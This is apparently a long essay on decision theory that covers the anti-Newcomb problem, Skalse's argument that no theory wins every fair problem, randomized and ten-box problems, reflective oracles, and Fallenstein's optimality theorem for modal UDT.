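| XDT's recommendation | Opaque box | XDT agent | One-boxing rival | Two-boxing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
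| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

In the top row, a rival who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than the XDT agent, while in the bottom row nobody gets more than the XDT agent. To be uniformly optimal on a class of problems that includes this one, XDT must therefore recommend taking both boxes, which leaves its followers with $1,000.

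Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be what a player gets if XDT recommends *a* and the player does *b*. No other theory does better than XDT if *u*(*a*, *a*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*) for every *b*, and only taking both boxes satisfies that condition. But XDT agents get the most money if XDT recommends the action that maximizes *u*(*a*, *a*), which is taking one box.

The less money the clear box contains, the more XDT agents lose by meeting the standard, and the smaller the advantage they deny a rival. Suppose the clear box contains a single dollar. If XDT recommends one box, its followers get $1,000,000 and a rival can get $1,000,001. If XDT recommends both, its followers get $1 and nobody gets more. Uniform optimality still requires XDT to recommend both boxes, so its followers give up $999,999 to stop someone else from getting a dollar more than they do.

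The same result shows what was missing from Yudkowsky's argument about Gloria, the agent who knows the expected payoff of each decision and picks the highest. Suppose Omega simulates Gloria. If she knew that one box would pay $1,000,000 and both would pay $1,001,000, she would take both. But then the simulated Gloria would also take both and the opaque box would be empty, so she can't have known those payoffs. The only payoffs she can know are $0 for one box and $1,000 for both. She takes both and gets only $1,000, although nobody beats her, as Yudkowsky argued.

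### The exchange between Kosoy and her critics

Kosoy accepts this result and says that an XDT agent should take both boxes. The commenter Manfred objected that "any decision algorithm has to lose on some problems", because Omega can design a problem around any algorithm. Manfred thought it fruitless to ask for a theory that never loses and said we need "a more generous criterion of goodness". He also saw no reason why XDT shouldn't get the million, since $1,000,000 is more than $1,000.

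Kosoy replied that Manfred was mixing up two problems. When Omega simulates UDT, a UDT agent gets $1,000,000 and an XDT agent gets more. When Omega simulates XDT, nobody can get more than $1,000, so an XDT agent who gets $1,000 hasn't lost to anyone. The reply is correct on this point. The anti-Newcomb problem doesn't prove that every theory must lose to some rival, because a theory can always tie by recommending both boxes.

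Manfred's other point still holds after the correction. An XDT agent's choice determines what the simulated XDT agent chose, so she can get $1,000,000 by taking one box. In Manfred's view she loses something either way. If she takes one box, she gets less than a CDT agent would, and if she takes both, she has chosen $1,000 over $1,000,000. Manfred also noticed that the best available result depends on when it is judged. It is $1,001,000 before Omega fills the boxes, but $1,000 afterwards, given that XDT recommends taking both.

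Kosoy insisted that the problem was decision-determined for every agent, paying $1,000 for taking both boxes and $0 for taking one. Manfred answered that Kosoy got these figures by assuming that XDT recommends taking both boxes, which was the point at issue.

She then explained that by the correct theory she meant the one a rational *precursor* should build, because building it yields at least as much as building any other. A precursor is the programmer or earlier agent who decides which agent to build. The precursor knows that Omega will simulate XDT no matter which agent she builds. If XDT recommends both boxes, the opaque box will be empty, and a one-boxing agent would get nothing.

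This definition lets Kosoy answer the charge of begging the question, because she no longer has to assume that XDT recommends both boxes. If XDT recommended one box, the precursor would expect a full box and would do best to build an agent that takes both and gets $1,001,000. XDT would then not be the theory the precursor should build, so it would not be correct by Kosoy's definition. Only a theory that recommends both boxes meets the definition. Manfred accepted the definition but read it differently, remarking that Kosoy was looking for "the fixed point of a process" and Manfred for a maximum. In the notation above, Kosoy wants a recommendation that remains the best reply when Omega simulates it, and Manfred wants the one with the highest *u*(*a*, *a*).

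Nate Soares made a similar objection in the same discussion. He said that Kosoy's reasoning "selects a decision theory that logically-causes the worse outcome", and he didn't think that was the right move. "Logically-causes" refers to what Soares and Fallenstein call a logical counterfactual, in which one imagines that a particular algorithm returns a different output and works out what else would be different. If XDT returned "one box", Omega's simulation of XDT would return it too, and the box would be full. The player has no physical effect on what is in the box, but XDT's output determines both her choice and the box's contents.

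Kosoy answered that logical causation in this sense is the wrong way to think about the problem, because the precursor loses nothing by choosing XDT over UDT. If Omega simulates XDT, a UDT agent also takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If Omega simulates UDT, an XDT agent does better than a UDT agent. Soares also told her that if she only wanted agents that do well on fair games, she should be much more explicit about it. She agreed and said she was aiming for optimality on decision-determined problems.

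Her answer is correct about the precursor's options, but it doesn't address Soares's objection. He was comparing a world in which XDT recommends taking both boxes with one in which it recommends taking one, not an XDT agent with a UDT agent in front of an empty box. XDT agents are $999,000 richer in the world where XDT recommends taking one box. But no one had said precisely how to reason about such worlds. Manfred complained in the same thread that the field was still waiting for a reasonable system of logical counterfactuals, and Kosoy described the logical expectation values in her own formulas as mostly wishful thinking so far.

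### Holding the prediction fixed

Kosoy's argument has the same form as the causalist's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. With its rows and columns swapped, the table for XDT has the same four payoffs as the table for Newcomb's problem, with "XDT recommends one box" in place of "Omega predicted one-boxing". The causalist says that the box is already full or empty, and that taking both pays $1,000 more either way. Kosoy likewise says that XDT's recommendation is already settled, and that building a two-boxer pays $1,000 more whatever XDT recommends. She also says that there is no way to change the fact that XDT two-boxes, much as a CDT agent says that it can't change what is in the box.

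Yet Kosoy's standard favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Omega there examines the agent that the precursor actually builds, so the precursor should build a one-boxer. This alone doesn't separate her from CDT, because a CDT precursor would do the same if it built its agent before Omega made the prediction. The theory that a CDT agent would build is called "Son-of-CDT". In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), dxu notes that Son-of-CDT ignores any correlation that already existed when it was built. Likewise, Kosoy's precursor in the anti-Newcomb problem ignores the correlation between the agent it builds and the copy of XDT that Omega already has.

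Kosoy's view and CDT give different answers when Omega has copied the precursor herself. Suppose that last week Omega ran its copy of the precursor, let the copy build an agent, and simulated that agent to decide whether to fill the box. A CDT precursor would reason that the box's contents are beyond her control and build a two-boxer. Kosoy says this is now the usual Newcomb problem and one-boxing is correct, because the precursor's decision is logically connected to what Omega simulated. Kosoy treats the prediction as fixed only if the match between XDT and Omega's program is a coincidence.

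That condition is hard to apply to XDT, because XDT is by definition the correct theory. If Omega has an old program that happens to be XDT, the match is a coincidence and Kosoy's argument holds. But Omega might instead have worked out which theory is correct and simulated that one, while the precursor is working out which theory is correct in order to build it. If both answer correctly, they will get the same answer for the same reason, so it is hard to see why the precursor should treat Omega's answer as fixed while she considers alternatives to her own. By the rule that Kosoy applies to the copied precursor, this looks more like Newcomb's problem, and the argument for taking one box applies again.

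*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* offers a more formal way of scoring theories, but it doesn't settle the matter. By its measure, two-boxing theories win by $1,000 when the player's theory has no influence on the prediction. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the player's theory has no influence on what Omega simulates, so the measure supports Kosoy. It does so only because it changes which theory the player has and keeps each theory's recommendations fixed. Soares wants to change what XDT recommends, and the paper's model of Newcomb's problem has no variable for that.

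Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each way of imagining the alternatives comes with its own principle of dominance between acts, so an appeal to dominance can't decide which way is right. The same applies to dominance between theories. Kosoy's conclusion follows from her definition of correctness, but that definition requires the precursor to hold Omega's program fixed, and people who agree with Soares's hypotheticals have no reason to accept that requirement.

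### Testing each theory on its own problem

Another way to compare the theories is to test each on its own version of a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that rewards people for acting differently from Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. Carl, who follows CDT, may do better than Fiona in this game, but they say that this comparison is unfair to her, and that her result should be compared with what Carl gets in the analogous game that rewards people for acting differently from him. A commenter on Kosoy's post had suggested something similar two years earlier, saying that failing in some worlds counts against a theory only if another theory doesn't suffer analogously. The commenter left open what "analogously" should mean.

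The analogous test is easy to identify in the anti-Newcomb problem because Omega can simulate any theory. The table shows the results for UDT, CDT and Kosoy's two-boxing version of XDT.

| | Omega simulates UDT | Omega simulates CDT | Omega simulates XDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| XDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

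CDT and XDT both dominate UDT when the agents are compared within each column, since they do better in the first column and tie in the others. But when Omega simulates the same theory that the agent follows, UDT agents get $1,000,000 and agents following either of the other theories get $1,000. CDT agents never do worse than anyone else here, partly because nobody can get more than $1,000 when Omega simulates CDT. CDT agents get $1,001,000 only when Omega has simulated a theory that recommends taking one box.

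So the comparison within columns gives UDT no credit for the million dollars that its recommendation puts in the box, and gives CDT full credit for collecting them. But the other comparison can't be the only test either. The rule "always take only the opaque box" does as well as UDT when Omega simulates it. When Omega simulates CDT, however, the rule's followers leave with nothing, although they could work out that the box is empty, while a UDT agent takes both boxes. Showing that UDT is better than this rule requires looking at problems that Omega builds around other theories, and the comparison within columns works well on those problems.

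Anyone who requires uniform optimality can at least satisfy that standard in the anti-Newcomb problem by accepting $1,000. XDT can't satisfy it if Omega rewards players for departing from whatever XDT recommends. Skalse uses a problem of this general kind to argue that, whatever XDT recommends, an XDT agent will end up with $1,000 less than an agent who follows some other theory.

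## Why no theory can win every fair problem

In the problem Skalse uses, the player may take only one of two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what XDT permits in this problem, then put $2,000 in the opaque box if XDT forbids taking it and left it empty otherwise. The player knows the rule. There are three cases, and in each, some rival theory does better than XDT.

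- **XDT permits only the clear box.** The opaque box contains $2,000. An XDT agent gets $1,000, and a rival who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- **XDT permits only the opaque box.** The opaque box is empty. An XDT agent gets nothing, and a rival who takes the clear box gets $1,000.
- **XDT permits either box.** The opaque box is again empty. A rival who always takes the clear box gets $1,000, while an XDT agent may take the empty box, or toss a coin and average $500.

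When XDT permits either box, an XDT agent who takes the clear box ties with the rival. Skalse replies that the tie isn't due to XDT, which would equally have let the agent get nothing. (Skalse's text says the agent who ties takes a full opaque box, but under the stated rule that box is empty, so the agent who ties must be the one who takes the clear box.) Adding a clause to XDT that tells its followers to take the clear box here produces a new theory, from which Skalse can build a new problem.

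A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, on which any consistent and computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a new set with an unprovable sentence of its own. (Others have carried out a version of the construction in provability logic.)

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, but some theories don't. Ratificationism, for example, permits only a choice that still looks best once the agent is sure she will make it, and some problems contain no such choice. If a theory's recommendation depends on the agent's prior, whoever fills the box can take the prior into account too.

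The argument also depends on which problems are in the class. No theory can be uniformly optimal on a class that contains, for every theory, the problem built from that theory, but a third theory could be uniformly optimal on a class that contained only the problems built from CDT and EDT. Optimality theorems are therefore still possible for restricted classes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposes "personal decision theory", on which agents maximize utility according to their own model of what it would be under each act, and proves the theory optimal under certain assumptions. If personal decision theory gives an answer in the version of Skalse's problem built from it, at least one of those assumptions must fail there.

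In the anti-Newcomb problem, XDT could avoid losing to anyone by recommending both boxes, although this cost its followers $999,000. In Skalse's problem, XDT can't avoid losing, because whichever box it recommends, a player does better by taking the other. If XDT recommends the clear box, a player gets $1,000 by taking it and $2,000 by taking the opaque box. If XDT recommends the opaque box, a player gets $0 by taking it and $1,000 by taking the clear box.

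A rival can win in Skalse's problem because the contents of the opaque box depend on XDT and not on the player, so her taking the box doesn't make it empty. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a problem with the same payoffs on a smaller scale, but in which the contents depend on the player. One option gives ½ for certain, and the other gives 1 if the player's own program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. They point out that a deterministic agent who knows every logical fact can't follow the standard advice to take the more valuable option, because she would know which option she was going to take and so know that the other was worth more. Yet nobody can outdo an agent who takes the ½, because anyone who takes the other option gets nothing.

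### Choosing at random

Kosoy discussed a similar problem, which she called "diagonal", in the comments on her post about UDT. Omega simulates XDT choosing from a finite list of options, and penalizes the player if her choice matches the simulated one. If XDT is deterministic, its followers always incur the penalty and a rival can always avoid it. Kosoy's solution is to give XDT a source of random bits, independent of the ones in Omega's simulation, and have it choose every option with equal probability. The simulated agent then picks each of the *n* options with probability 1/*n*, so every player has a 1/*n* chance of a penalty whatever she chooses.

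XDT must choose each of the *n* options with exactly equal probability. Otherwise, a rival can pick the option XDT is least likely to choose and incur the penalty less than 1/*n* of the time, while XDT agents incur it more than 1/*n* of the time.

One commenter on drnickbone's post thinks that problems like this come up all the time and are the reason decision theories have to be non-deterministic. For example, a thief tries the safe combination he thinks the owner would choose, and a guard waits on the route he thinks a prisoner would take.

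Randomizing doesn't help in Skalse's problem as stated, because the rule depends on what XDT permits, and a theory that requires a coin toss permits both boxes. But suppose Omega simulates an XDT agent once and puts $2,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes the clear one. If XDT agents take the opaque box with probability *p*, that box is worth $2,000 × (1 − *p*) on average to anyone who takes it. When *p* is ½, both boxes are worth $1,000 on average, so no rival can do better on average than an XDT agent.

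But XDT agents could get more than that. Their average payoff is $1,000 × (1 − *p*) + $2,000 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is ¼. They would then average $1,125, but a rival who always took the opaque box would average $1,500. So uniform optimality is possible in this version, but it makes XDT agents poorer, as it does in the anti-Newcomb problem. Here they lose an average of $125.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, formalize the idea of escaping by chance. Their oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would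 be false. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that it must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold in the question, but may answer at random when the two are equal. The oracle can therefore answer yes half the time, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues show that causal agents with such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium against one another, meaning that each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

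### The ten-box problem

drnickbone's 2012 post already contained a problem that defeats random choice. Omega shows the player ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and lets her take one. Omega has simulated the problem many times with a TDT agent as the player, and has put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie for least likely, the money goes in the one with the lowest number. A commenter pointed out that Omega can do this with any theory, so let it simulate XDT.

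The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest can't be more than 10%. Omega puts the money in the box an XDT agent is least likely to choose, so she wins at most 10% of the time. Her best strategy is to choose every box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, Omega puts the money in box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. A rival who can work this out takes box 1 and gets $1,000,000 every time. With a thousand boxes, the XDT agent would average $1,000 and the rival would still get the million.

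In Kosoy's diagonal problem, the penalty depends on a single random choice that nobody can foresee. In the ten-box problem, the location of the money depends on XDT's *probabilities*, which anyone who knows XDT can calculate, including an XDT agent. The agent may know that the money is in box 1, but if XDT told her to take box 1, Omega would have put the money somewhere else.

The rival's advantage comes from the tie-breaking rule. One commenter suggested that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities by running XDT repeatedly. Omega would then almost never see an exact tie, so it would put the money in whichever box the simulated agents happened to take least often, and every player would have a 10% chance of picking that box. drnickbone answered that Omega could inspect the program to see where it uses random bits, or could count the boxes as tied if their frequencies didn't differ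 significantly after a billion runs. The first method might fail on a program that keeps calling for more random bits depending on the earlier ones, and drnickbone thought the second might give the simulated theory slightly more than a 10% chance. A reflective oracle wouldn't help, since it may answer at random just when Omega needs to detect a tie. But if XDT draws a number from 1 to 10, Omega can tell from the program that the probabilities are equal.

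drnickbone later considered a way for TDT agents to improve their chances. Each agent derives a favorite number, 1 or 2, from its own source code and always takes that box. If the simulated agent's favorite is 1, the money is in box 2, and if its favorite is 2, the money is in box 1. A player who doesn't know which agent Omega simulated wins half the time, and so does the best-informed rival.

The favorite-number strategy works only if Omega simulates one agent and keeps its code secret. If Omega simulates a large random sample of TDT agents, they take boxes 1 and 2 about equally often and never take box 3, so the money is in box 3 and the strategy always fails. The agents then do best by going back to choosing uniformly, and a rival who takes box 1 wins every time.

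*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang 2020) proves a related result that doesn't involve comparing an agent with rivals. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. Omega knows the agent's beliefs and puts a prize in one of *n* numbered boxes, choosing the lowest-numbered one that she thinks she will take with probability at most 1/*n*. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1. She knows where the prize is, but also believes there is at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance that she will take a different box. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% sure that she will choose badly by her own standards.

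Hoang notes that this result doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent for choosing well in unknown environments, because AIXI's mathematical framework doesn't let rewards depend on how sure the agent is of its own decision. As a result, nothing in AIXI's environment can study AIXI and act on what it learns, which Hoang considers unrealistic. Hoang concludes that a procedure may often choose the best option but can't always do so, and compares this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which suggest that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms.

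### Random bits that Omega can't see

A critic told Kosoy that Omega could predict the probabilities with which an agent chooses, and could set a problem that penalizes any particular set of them. Kosoy replied that this fails in two simple cases. If Omega measures the player's own probabilities and penalizes a pattern it has announced, she can adopt a different pattern. If Omega measures XDT's probabilities and penalizes a player according to how likely XDT was to make her choice, XDT can choose uniformly and everyone does equally well. (The ten-box problem escapes this reply because of its tie-breaking rule, which treats box 1 differently from other boxes that XDT was just as likely to take.)

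Kosoy then proposed a harder problem. Omega copies the player, runs the copies many times to measure the probabilities of her choices, does the same for XDT, and penalizes her if the two sets of probabilities closely match. An XDT agent always matches, however she randomizes, while an agent using another theory can avoid the penalty by choosing with different enough probabilities.

Kosoy's solution is to give the agent random bits that all her copies share but nobody else, including Omega, can read. Her builder could give her a random password before Omega copies her. Kosoy doesn't explain how the agent would use the password, but presumably it would select one of many possible patterns. All her copies would follow that pattern, while Omega's standard version of XDT, which lacks the password, would probably follow another.

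The critic complained that this defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor. Kosoy disagreed. She wanted a theory that is optimal on as wide a natural class of problems as possible, and a class that allows secret passwords is still much wider than the class of action-determined problems, since it includes Newcomb's problem. She is right about Newcomb's problem, because Omega can copy the password with the rest of the agent and run the copy without reading it. But a password doesn't help XDT in the ten-box problem if Omega gives every simulated agent a fresh one. Averaged over all the passwords, there is still some box that XDT chooses with a probability of at most 10%, and a rival can work out which box it is.

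Sharing random bits can also be harmful. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an agent who can pay $1 for one of two boxes, after a predictor has put $3 in the box that a simulated copy of her didn't take. If the agent and the copy randomize independently, she can choose each box half the time and make 50 cents on average. If they share bits, they always choose the same box, which is empty, so her best policy is to buy nothing. An agent therefore needs shared bits for Kosoy's problem and independent bits for this one.

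A predictor can also penalize an agent for randomizing at all, as Nozick's original predictor did. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, argue that an agent's decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if nobody can predict how the coin will land. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to hide whether she was randomizing. They think that someone who assumes she can do this might as well say that Newcomb's problem is impossible or irrelevant. I think this shows that Kosoy's critic is largely right. Omega can still predict in some problems when the agent has secret random bits, but those bits secure uniform optimality only by limiting what Omega can find out.

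### Calling the problem unfair

Skalse considers three replies to the argument. The first is that the two-box problem is unfair and doesn't belong in the class, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes it. Everyone who takes a given box gets the same amount, a better choice than XDT's is available, and whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know anything about the player. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse for the claim that no theory can always get the highest payoff, but unlike Skalse's problem, their example is plainly unfair because it pays agents simply for using a particular theory.

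A commenter on drnickbone's post suggested excluding every problem in which Omega simulates a particular theory, but noted that a computation can amount to simulating XDT without mentioning XDT. In drnickbone's example, Omega forecasts the future, samples agents from it, and puts the million in whichever of ten boxes those agents are least likely to take. This description names no theory, but if almost everyone in the future follows XDT, the problem is practically the same as the original.

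A rule broad enough to exclude that case would also exclude many others. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that players in ordinary games reason about what the others will choose, and that one player may gain by proving another's beliefs about her wrong. Whenever two XDT agents play each other, the result depends on what XDT recommends. If all such games were unfair, a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent would be unfair too, and that is one of the cases that TDT and its successors are supposed to handle well.

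A narrower rule would exempt each theory only from the problem built from it. Each theory would then be judged on a slightly different set of problems, so "at least as well on every problem" would no longer refer to a single set.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like a simple formal criterion for telling fair dilemmas from unfair ones, to test more systematically whether FDT outperforms its competitors on all the fair ones. Under the definition of fairness they have given, FDT doesn't, because someone can build Skalse's problem from FDT. A new definition might save the claim, but it would need some independent motivation.

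Another commenter on drnickbone's post concluded more modestly that problems like these can't be used to rank theories unless agents are particularly likely to face one of them. Every theory fails the problem built from it, so a theory could still be the best overall by doing better on other problems. That is reasonable, but it replaces uniform optimality with a ranking that depends on how much weight each problem gets.

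### Saying that the agents face different problems

Another reply is that XDT and its rival aren't facing the same problem, so the rival hasn't outperformed XDT at anything. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two agents' situations can be the same:

- They are **physically equivalent** if they have the same possible states and actions, and the actions have the same consequences and utilities.
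- They are **experientially equivalent** if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are **epistemically equivalent** if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Agents in physically equivalent situations usually also observe the same things and reach the same beliefs. In the two-box problem, an XDT agent and her rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but their situations are not epistemically equivalent if each knows which theory she follows. When the XDT agent supposes that she will take the opaque box, she must also suppose that XDT permits this and that the box is empty. Her rival can suppose that she herself will take the opaque box without learning anything about XDT. If agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, Skalse's argument fails.

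Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent and an EDT agent each know which theory they follow. The CDT agent can predict that she will take both boxes and infer that the opaque box is empty, while the EDT agent can predict that she will take one and infer that it is full. Their beliefs differ, so by this reply's standard they face different problems. A defender of EDT or FDT who uses the reply against Skalse's argument then can't say that one-boxers do better than two-boxers at the same problem. Skalse notes that the comparison survives if the agents can't predict their own choices, but a theory's advocates probably wouldn't want its best evidence to depend on its followers being unable to do so.

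Taken literally, the standard excludes even more than this. If one agent is certain that she follows CDT and another is certain that she follows EDT, their beliefs about which theory the agent follows already differ, so they would never face the same problem, even when choosing between $10 and $20. To avoid this, the standard would have to count only beliefs relevant to the payoffs and specify which beliefs those are.

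Under Schwarz's standard, two agents face the same choice only if their boxes have the same contents. This standard gives the opposite results. It excuses CDT in Newcomb's problem but not in Skalse's problem when Omega builds it from CDT, because the boxes in Skalse's problem contain the same money for everyone.

### Saying that the right choice can pay less

The remaining reply is that XDT chooses correctly even though its followers end up poorer than the rival's. A correct choice can leave people poorer when they lack information. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually irrational, even if the ticket turns out to win. But Skalse points out that players in the two-box problem have information that logically determines what is in the opaque box, so bad luck can't explain the difference.

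A better defense is that XDT should recommend the clear box because its followers then get $1,000, but would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. Soares reasoned the same way about the anti-Newcomb problem.

Skalse accepts that this may be satisfactory, but objects that if XDT is right to take the clear box, its rival surely isn't wrong to take the opaque box and leave with $2,000. Two agents with the same options and the same money in front of them would then have different rational choices merely because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this, and suspects that any attempt to do so would involve claiming that the agents face different problems, which would bring back the trouble with Newcomb's problem.

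The reply also requires XDT's followers to pass up money they know how to get. In the two-box problem, an XDT agent who has followed the argument knows that the opaque box contains $2,000, but she takes the $1,000. In the ten-box problem, she knows that the million is in box 1 but chooses a box at random, so nine times out of ten she gets nothing.

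## Optimality when the agent can prove enough

Someone who has already seen a problem that a theory fails can often repair the theory for that case, though the repaired theory will fail a problem of its own. In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved a theorem of this kind about *modal UDT*, a version of UDT that chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. On every problem in a broad class of fair ones, modal UDT does as well as any agent could if someone first gives it a suitable extra axiom. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein then proved a stronger version that Paul Christiano had suggested.

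### Agents and universes as formulas

Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, had earlier turned Dai's picture of Newcomb's problem into code, with a "universe" program that runs the agent's program and returns the payoff. The agent knows the code of both programs and can look for proofs about what the universe returns. It can't find an action's payoff by running the universe, because the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe again, and so on forever.

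The proofs start from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express "this program outputs 1" and even "PA proves that this program outputs 1". Provability logic represents only the logical structure of such statements, using "and", "or", "not", "if" and a box, □, for "PA proves that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Kurt Gödel noted in 1933 that provability can be treated as an operator like "necessarily". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used the logic to design programs that read each other's code and can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Slepnev then proposed restating his model of UDT in the same logic.

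Fallenstein defines an agent as a list of formulas, one for each action, where provability logic proves that exactly one formula is true but need not prove which. A universe is a similar list for the possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. A decision problem is a universe with a gap for the agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a gap for the universe. A decision theory may mention the universe only inside boxes, so the agent can act on what PA proves about the universe but can't run it. This restriction prevents the endless loop and, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, guarantees that any theory and any problem fit together in exactly one way, so the agent's action and the resulting outcome are always well defined.

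A decision problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein asks for slightly more, namely that provability logic can prove this. If *a* and *b* stand for the actions of two agents, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) for the outcomes they get, a problem is *provably extensional* when the following is a theorem:

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*))

A problem meets this condition if it mentions the player's action only outside provability operators. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem does, because the universe program runs the agent and doesn't look for proofs about it. Any agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

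### How modal UDT chooses

Modal UDT has a list of outcomes from best to worst and a list of actions in a fixed order. It chooses in three steps:

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order, checking whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Take the first action that passes.
2. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the actions again.
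3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take the first action on the list.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent gets 3 if it defects while the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the copy defects. It first looks for an action that provably yields 3, but there isn't one, because the copy always does the same thing. It then looks for an action that provably yields 2, finds that cooperating does, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told which part of the universe is its copy, because the proof establishes how the copy's action depends on its own.

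No computer could run this procedure. A search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end, so the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of choosing the best action, not a practical program.

The order of the search protects the agent from a mistake. In logic, "if I take this action, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the action, whatever the action would really have paid. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can mislead an agent that looks for a proof of each action's payoff and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and knows that it would find a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0", if there were one, before any proof of the true payoff.

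- Imagine that PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
- PA then proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore also proves "if I take the $10, I get $0".
- The agent finds that proof, compares $0 with $5, and takes the $5.

So PA can prove that if it proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves any statement S for which it can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true". PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes it.

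Modal UDT avoids the trap by first looking for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since an if-then statement is true when its "if" part is false. The search would then stop at the best outcome. If PA proves only truths, the agent can't take the action that PA proved it doesn't take, so it would take another action that really does yield the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for simple agents of this type, only a search that begins with the highest possible payoff for every action is guaranteed to find the best action.

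Slepnev's model has a more explicit safeguard, devised by Vladimir Nesov, which its users call "playing chicken with the universe". Before evaluating anything, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Taking the action would make the theorem false, and PA proves only truths, so PA never proves that the agent won't take an action. Benson-Tilsen finds the method unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and because it might delete the safeguard if it could edit its own code.

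Neither method helps when UDT analyzes someone else's choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine asking UDT whether High, Med or Low would be the best action for a program that always outputs Low. High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA can prove that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that if the program outputs Med, the program gets 3. If UDT considers Med before High, it will name Med as the program's best action.

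### "Evil" problems

Fallenstein used these definitions to turn drnickbone's argument into a theorem about every modal decision theory, and called the resulting problems "evil". For any theory with at least two actions and two outcomes, the evil problem is a universe that computes what the theory does in that same problem. A player gets the second-best outcome for taking the same action as the theory, and the best outcome for taking any other. The definition refers to itself, but it is valid because of the result that a theory and a problem fit together in exactly one way. The player's action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

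The evil problem built from modal UDT itself has two buttons. The *basic agent* is modal UDT reasoning only from PA. The universe computes which button the basic agent presses, then pays $10 to anyone who presses that button and $20 to anyone who presses the other.

The basic agent first looks for a button that provably pays $20. It knows that it will press whatever the basic agent presses, so PA could prove that a button pays it $20 only by proving that it doesn't press that button, and the order of the search rules this out. It then looks for a button that provably pays $10. Left is the first button on its list and provably pays $10, so it presses left and gets $10. An agent that always presses right, without reasoning, gets $20.

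This shows that the basic agent does worse than a replacement would have done. It doesn't follow that the agent should have pressed right, since the universe would then have paid $10 for right instead. Fallenstein also draws this distinction, which divided Soares and Kosoy over the anti-Newcomb problem. Evil problems don't look especially troubling if the agent is compared with how the same theory would have done had it chosen differently. However, the optimality theorem uses the more demanding comparison with every possible replacement.

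### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs from PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent could get on that problem. She had worked out a similar result with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares for agents that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

The proof starts from the fact that, in an extensional problem, each action gives the same outcome to every agent that takes it. Let φ be the full list of actions and their outcomes, which exists even though it may be hard to discover. In the button problem, φ is "pressing left pays $10 and pressing right pays $20".

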